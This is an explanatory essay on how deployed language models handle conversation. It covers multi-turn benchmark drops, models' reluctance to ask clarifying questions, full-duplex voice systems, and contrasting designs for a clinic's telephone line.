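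By late 2026 models could solve much harder problems. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

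The model had no existing description of this result to rewrite. Any bias in its training text would have been towards the wrong answer, since Erdős's conjecture was the familiar position. Every step of the proof also has to be about points and distances, because a step that only sounded like mathematics would have failed the check.

Wallis's best reply is that reasoning is a practice that people write down. One of his cognitive tools is using memorised small sums to add large numbers. Textbooks, papers and forums contain a vast number of worked solutions. A model that has learned how such solutions proceed can write one line by line, with each line an easy step from those before it, and enough of these steps can reach a new result.

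Some of the evidence in this section supports him. Models that can't combine two facts silently can do so when they write the first one down. In Anthropic's experiment, removing the unspoken words hurt the model's school mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward written reasoning that ends in a correct answer, so the model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. That makes it more like the robot that remembers which paths ended in eating than like a reader of other people's descriptions.

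However, this reply makes the hypothesis much harder to test. If "practice" includes proving a theorem, then it includes reasoning about things in symbols, which Wallis introduced practices to replace. Any success would then count as evidence that the model had captured the practice, and any failure as evidence that it lacked a cognitive tool. Wallis could avoid this by specifying in advance which tools a model has and what it should be unable to do without them.

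Karmim and colleagues' design suggests a way to test such a prediction. Researchers could train a model to write down the friend's name before giving the birthday, using only some of the invented people, and then ask about the others. A model that succeeds only with people from the training examples has stored particular performances, while one that succeeds with everyone has learned a procedure with a blank for the person. Such a procedure is still a practice, of the kind Worden and Tomasello describe, but Wallis's theory of recorded sequences doesn't yet explain where the blanks come from.

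## How deployed language systems handle conversation

Developers usually test a language model by giving it a complete task and marking its answer. Pragmatics-first accounts suggest testing how it responds to an incomplete request. If a customer asks "Do you sell stamps?" without saying which class she wants or how many, a good clerk finds out. A system that knows how such exchanges work should likewise make a sensible next move. Deployed systems handle complete tasks much better than incomplete requests.

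### The same task in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks from standard tests and split each into pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour after melting, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then gives the other facts one at a time in later messages.

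Another language model played the user. It had all the pieces of the task and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever fitted best and rewording it. The model under test was not told that more details were coming. A program graded each answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. Wrong answers were not penalized if the model eventually answered correctly.

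Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted the tasks in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with the details given either all at once or bit by bit over several messages. Their scores were on average 39% lower when the details came bit by bit. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 46 out of 100 on database queries and from 92 to 71 on school arithmetic. Splitting up the details had little effect by itself, because models that got all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score.

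The models became much less consistent but only somewhat less capable. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. Scores on a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) fell only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a further test of two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both got lost even when a task was split across just two messages.

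When a request is missing details, a model typically fills them in itself, gives a full answer too early, and then relies on that answer. For example, if a user says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, the model may answer that he needs three hours. If the user then mentions that the snowballs are melting, the model needs to start again, but it often only adjusts its earlier answer.

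Nobody gave people the same test, so the results don't show how far models fall short of a human helper. The simulated user is also designed to release facts, not to object to a wrong answer, whereas the builder objects when his assistant picks up the wrong stone. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse, because real users can wander off the subject or never give all the details. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) provides some evidence from real use. It sorts failures in a company's production conversations into six recurring kinds that depend on keeping track of earlier turns, though it also reports many failures of other kinds.

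In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), models answered real patients' questions over several turns, and a judge scored the answers out of 100. GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 afterwards, and the older GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so these drops are weaker evidence than results from a test that holds the task constant.

### Asking before answering

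When a request is incomplete, the obvious response is to ask for clarification. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Omar Shaikh and colleagues measured how often models do so. They took conversations between people, had a model write the next reply in place of the person, and counted "grounding acts", which establish common ground, such as clarifying, acknowledging and asking a follow-up question. The models' replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain such an act.

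*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) analyzed logs of people talking to chatbots and human assistants. Models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. The study also turned about 1,800 opening requests from the logs into a benchmark. For a request like "write me a resume", a model should ask a question, because its reply can't be very useful without facts about the person. Other requests need no question, and a model that always asks one fails on those.

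The comparison with people is slightly unfair, because someone who types a request into a chatbot may prefer a quick guess that they can correct. A guess can also serve as a question, as "She had a boy?" does in conversational repair, and a draft résumé with invented details could serve the same purpose. But this only works if the model drops the guess as soon as the user corrects it, and Laban and colleagues found that models tend to hold on to their guesses.

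### Why models answer too soon

There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Missing practice.** The model has not learned how people work out a request together. Wallis would expect this to show up as failure in some kinds of exchange and not others.
- **Training incentives.** The model could ask, but post-training rewards single complete answers.
- **Limited ability.** Keeping track of a conversation is hard, and better models will do it better.

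Some evidence supports limited ability as an explanation for why models do worse when a task is split across a conversation. Laban's team repeated their tests with newer models, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 627 tasks scored from 0 to 1. Splitting the task lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. These are modest improvements for such a long period of progress. However, OpenAI recommends Luna for high-volume jobs such as scheduling, so its score doesn't show what the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

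Skill at tasks is also a poor guide to skill in conversation. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete tasks in Li and colleagues' study but not the smallest loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer, and the best method for complete questions lost the most when the question came in parts. On MultiChallenge, Scale Labs' test of multi-turn conversation, Gemini's score nearly doubled over successive generations, but GPT-5.1 Thinking scored only 0.22 points out of 100 higher than GPT-5 Thinking. Ability alone does not explain why a model that can work out how fast Jay's snowballs melt loses track when it hears about the melting last.

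The best evidence for the role of training incentives comes from Shaikh and colleagues' first study, which found that post-training on typical preference data reduces the number of grounding acts. This makes sense because raters usually compare two replies to the same message, and a reply that asks a question leaves the task undone. Raters never see the next turn, when the benefit of the question would appear.

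The finding counts against the simplest version of the missing-practice explanation, because a model can't lose a habit it never had. Written text contains many clarifying questions, and a network trained on it can produce them. Wallis could say instead that post-training teaches a model to treat every message as an exam question, so it misidentifies the practice in progress. That is reasonable, but it makes the two explanations hard to separate, since the training causes the error.

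One way to distinguish failing to recognise that a request is incomplete from failing to act on that recognition is to look inside the model. If its internal activity registers that a request is incomplete and it answers anyway, it has recognised the situation but not acted on it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) provides 423 conversations for this test, in which a task is revealed piece by piece. A fixed rule labels each of 1,661 points in them as answerable or not yet answerable. In about a fifth of the original conversations, the user gives all the necessary information early, so a probe of the model's activity can't succeed just by counting turns.

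Li and colleagues also separated the causes by editing the conversations. They kept the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged.", then had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, compared with an average loss of about 0.19 from splitting the tasks, which suggests that premature answers were not the main cause. Scores for choosing the right software commands rose by 0.223, while scores for writing code fell by 0.133, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are often useful.

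Premature answers therefore explain part of the problem, and a large part for some tasks. The remaining loss is puzzling, because the model now has every fact and none of its own misleading answers. Some of the user's messages may make less sense without the replies they responded to. Models may also have had too little training on requests that users build up over several turns. In that case they would simply lack practice, which more training of the right kind should supply.

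### Repeating, restarting and retraining

Laban and colleagues tried two simple remedies. The user either repeats all the earlier pieces of the request with each new one or restates everything in a final message. The table gives GPT-4o's average score on four of the six task types.

| How GPT-4o received the task | Score |
|---|---|
| One message, original wording | 93.0 |
| One message, list of pieces | 90.9 |
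| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

The last method ends with the same list that scored 90.9 on its own, so the 14-point difference comes from the conversation before it. The method is unrealistic because a system can't know which message will be the last. The Decoder reports the researchers' advice, which is to ask the model to summarise the requests, then paste the summary into a new chat.

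These remedies turn a conversation back into a single complete task. Some methods that *SeDT* (2026) reviews automate this by having a program rebuild one full instruction from the conversation before the model answers. This is sensible engineering, but the model never learns to help someone who doesn't yet know what she wants, which is the ability a pragmatics-first designer cares about.

Other researchers train models on whole conversations. Li and colleagues mention reinforcement learning that gets gradually harder, and training on conversations with the misleading replies removed. Such training can reward a model for asking a question that leads to a better answer. The small-model experiments described earlier were a limited version of this, and in several of them the teacher scored a reply without continuing the conversation.

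### Testing the moves in a telephone call

Most conversations don't end in a final answer that is easy to mark. Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025), in *The conversational action test*, propose judging a system by its individual moves. An analyst chooses a setting, such as booking by telephone, and collects recordings of the system and of people doing the same task. The analyst then picks a move that people make routinely, defines what counts as doing it successfully, and checks whether the system does so and whether the other person treats the system as a competent caller.

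They applied the method to Google Duplex, a program from 2018 that rang restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. Google later withdrew it. They compared its calls with hundreds of calls between people, including calls to doctors' surgeries and vets. Duplex opened its calls well, returning the greeting and giving its reason for calling, often with an "um" just before the request, where human callers put one. Its developers said that these hesitations masked processing delays, but the placement suggests that Duplex had also learned a pattern from recorded calls.

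When an opening went slightly wrong, Duplex said "Hello?", the other person said hello again, and the call restarted. Human callers do this too. Albert and colleagues call it a "passing device", Garfinkel's term for a way of getting through a moment that might expose someone. Wallis's telephone program does much the same when it says "Hello?" to a silent caller.

Duplex was weaker at repair. In one call it asked for a table on "Wednesday the seventh", and the restaurant employee asked, "For seven people?" Duplex answered that it was for four people. This was correct, but a person would probably have realised that the "seven" came from the date and would have repeated the date too. The employee had to ask when the booking was for.

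The five complete calls all come from Google's own publicity and were apparently edited, so they are weak evidence about Duplex and no evidence about today's systems. Some of the judgements are also debatable. Albert and colleagues call Duplex imprecise for answering "Sorry, what day?" with both the day and the date, but plenty of people would do the same. Their method does show where a call went wrong and who put it right, which a test of whether listeners can tell a machine from a person can't do. Albert and colleagues mention Lenny, a set of 16 recorded remarks in an old man's voice, which keeps telemarketers talking without understanding a word they say.

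### Listening while speaking

Older voice systems could hardly take part in repair because they worked in strict turns. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models that turned speech into text, wrote a reply, and turned the reply into speech. Its successor used a single model but still waited for silence before answering, so it could treat a pause for thought as the end of a turn. Such a system could have answered the woman from Duluth when she paused after "November second", before she began to correct herself.

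Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, describes a system without turns. The company trained a model from scratch to work in steps of 200 milliseconds, which it calls micro-turns:

1. The model takes in the last 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text.
2. It produces 200 milliseconds of its own output, which may be speech or silence.
3. Both go into one continuous record, and the model starts the next step.

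Because silence and overlapping speech are part of the record, the model can learn what usually follows them. No separate program decides when the user has finished speaking. The model can also speak while it listens or watches, for example to correct a user's pronunciation as she reads aloud or to count her push-ups. When a question needs longer thought, the model passes the whole conversation to a second model in the background and keeps talking.

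The table compares the system with two competitors that also answer in speech.

| | Thinking Machines | GPT-realtime-2.0, least reasoning | GPT-realtime-2.0, most reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, least reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying (seconds) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Handling interruptions, "mhm" and background talk | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Following spoken instructions (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 |

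The new design did much better on timing, while GPT-realtime-2.0 with the most reasoning was better at following instructions. In July, OpenAI adopted a similar design in its GPT-Live model, which listens and speaks at once and hands harder questions to another model. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported a gain of 30 percentage points over its previous voice model on a test of this kind. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that the tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often with GPT-Live than with earlier turn-based systems.

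These systems support one claim of interactive accounts, that timing and overlap are part of conversational skill rather than an extra layer on top of language. Their division of labour resembles Wallis's distinction between fluent practice and deliberate thought, although the engineers chose it because careful reasoning takes too long to fit between turns.

The tests cover only part of that claim. In the test where Thinking Machines scored 77.8, the model responds to recorded speech, so the other person can't react to what it says. A short delay also isn't always right, because people hear hesitation as a sign of an unwelcome answer. A system that says "No records match" after 0.4 seconds would sound as blunt as the one that annoyed the woman from Duluth.

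### Whether the architecture is the limit

The philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) argue in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* that the problem may have a more basic cause than training. They ask what a system would need in order to follow human norms for handling context, and compare a conversation to a game with a scoreboard. In one example, Alice says that she saw John at the library, and Bob replies that studying won't help him with his exam. Bob's reply adds to the score, without stating it, that John was studying. Alice removes this by saying that he was reading a novel.

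Some proponents of pragmatics-first accounts see two obstacles for language models. The first is that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long conversation may outgrow it. Keeping more text risks "context collapse", in which material from different occasions or audiences gets mixed together. For example, a remark someone made while joking with a chatbot might affect its advice to her about work. The second is that developers fix much of the context in advance, by writing standing instructions and training the model to play one character, whereas people build up the context together as they talk.

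The limited context window can't explain the failures Laban and colleagues found, because most of their conversations were far too short to fill it. The failures appeared after two messages. In scoreboard terms, the models behaved as though they had added a guess to the score and couldn't remove it. It looks like training could improve this.

Recent voice systems also answer part of the second objection, since a model that takes in new speech while it talks can change course mid-sentence. But Thinking Machines Lab says that very long sessions still need careful handling because sound and video fill the context window quickly. Developers who use GPT-Live-1 still set its tone and style in standing instructions. This matters less for some jobs, such as a receptionist's, where callers would expect a person to keep to a fixed role too.

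### Three designs for a clinic's telephone line

Suppose a clinic wants a system to answer its telephone. Designers who follow the three accounts of meaning would start in different places.

| Designer | Builds | Collects | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | A model of doctors, times and patients, a grammar that turns requests into database queries, and rules for missing details | The clinic's booking rules, and experts' lists of what callers ask | How many requests become the right query and the right booking |
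| Statistical | A network that predicts what a receptionist would say, with a connection to the booking system | As many transcripts as possible, and ratings of replies | How probable the network finds real receptionists' replies, and how many calls end in a booking |
| Pragmatics-first | A system that recognises which kind of call is in progress, makes the usual next move, and can recover when it's wrong | Recordings of real calls, especially the ones that run into trouble | Whether callers treat each reply as fitting, and how often they have to repeat or correct something |

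In one of Albert and colleagues' recordings, a caller asks a surgery for an appointment on Friday afternoon. The receptionist says "This Friday," and the caller says yes. All three designers could get their systems to do this. The symbolic program would find two possible dates and have a rule for asking which one the caller meant. The statistical system would have been trained on similar replies. The pragmatics-first designer would also notice that "This Friday" lets the caller confirm the date with one word, while "Which Friday do you mean?" requires her to specify it herself.

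The designs differ in how they handle a caller who says, "I've been getting terrible headaches lately." At a clinic, this is usually a request for an appointment. A symbolic program needs a rule that connects the complaint to the request. A general language model may offer a page of advice about headaches, because such advice follows similar remarks in much of its training text. Someone who had listened to the clinic's calls would know that the receptionist next asks how soon the caller needs to see a doctor.

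This applies Wallis's suggestion of studying how people manage an encounter and teaching models the practice they lack. The recordings have to be of real encounters. Albert and colleagues describe a study of calls to vets in which real pet owners answered the receptionist's questions fluently, while "mystery shoppers" sent to test the service hesitated and delayed their answers. A designer who relied on actors, or on another language model playing the patient, would learn from conversations that differ from real ones.

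Even so, the pragmatics-first designer would need parts of the other two designs. Some headaches are emergencies, so a clinic will want an explicit rule that passes those calls to a person, however the conversation has gone. The appointment book is also a symbolic model. The network that recognises the headache remark as a request will almost certainly be statistical, and such networks are already replacing hand-written code. One company that handles patients' calls told OpenAI that it had removed 23,000 lines of code by moving to GPT-Live-1.

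The pragmatics-first designer mostly adds a choice of what to record and measure. If Duplex had been the clinic's caller, a count of successful bookings would have missed the confusion over "seven", because the employee sorted it out. The clinic's system might likewise book every appointment correctly while its patients repaired all the misunderstandings. Someone would have to listen to the calls to find this out. That is slower than counting bookings, so a clinic with a few hundred calls a week could start with the ones in which callers repeated themselves.
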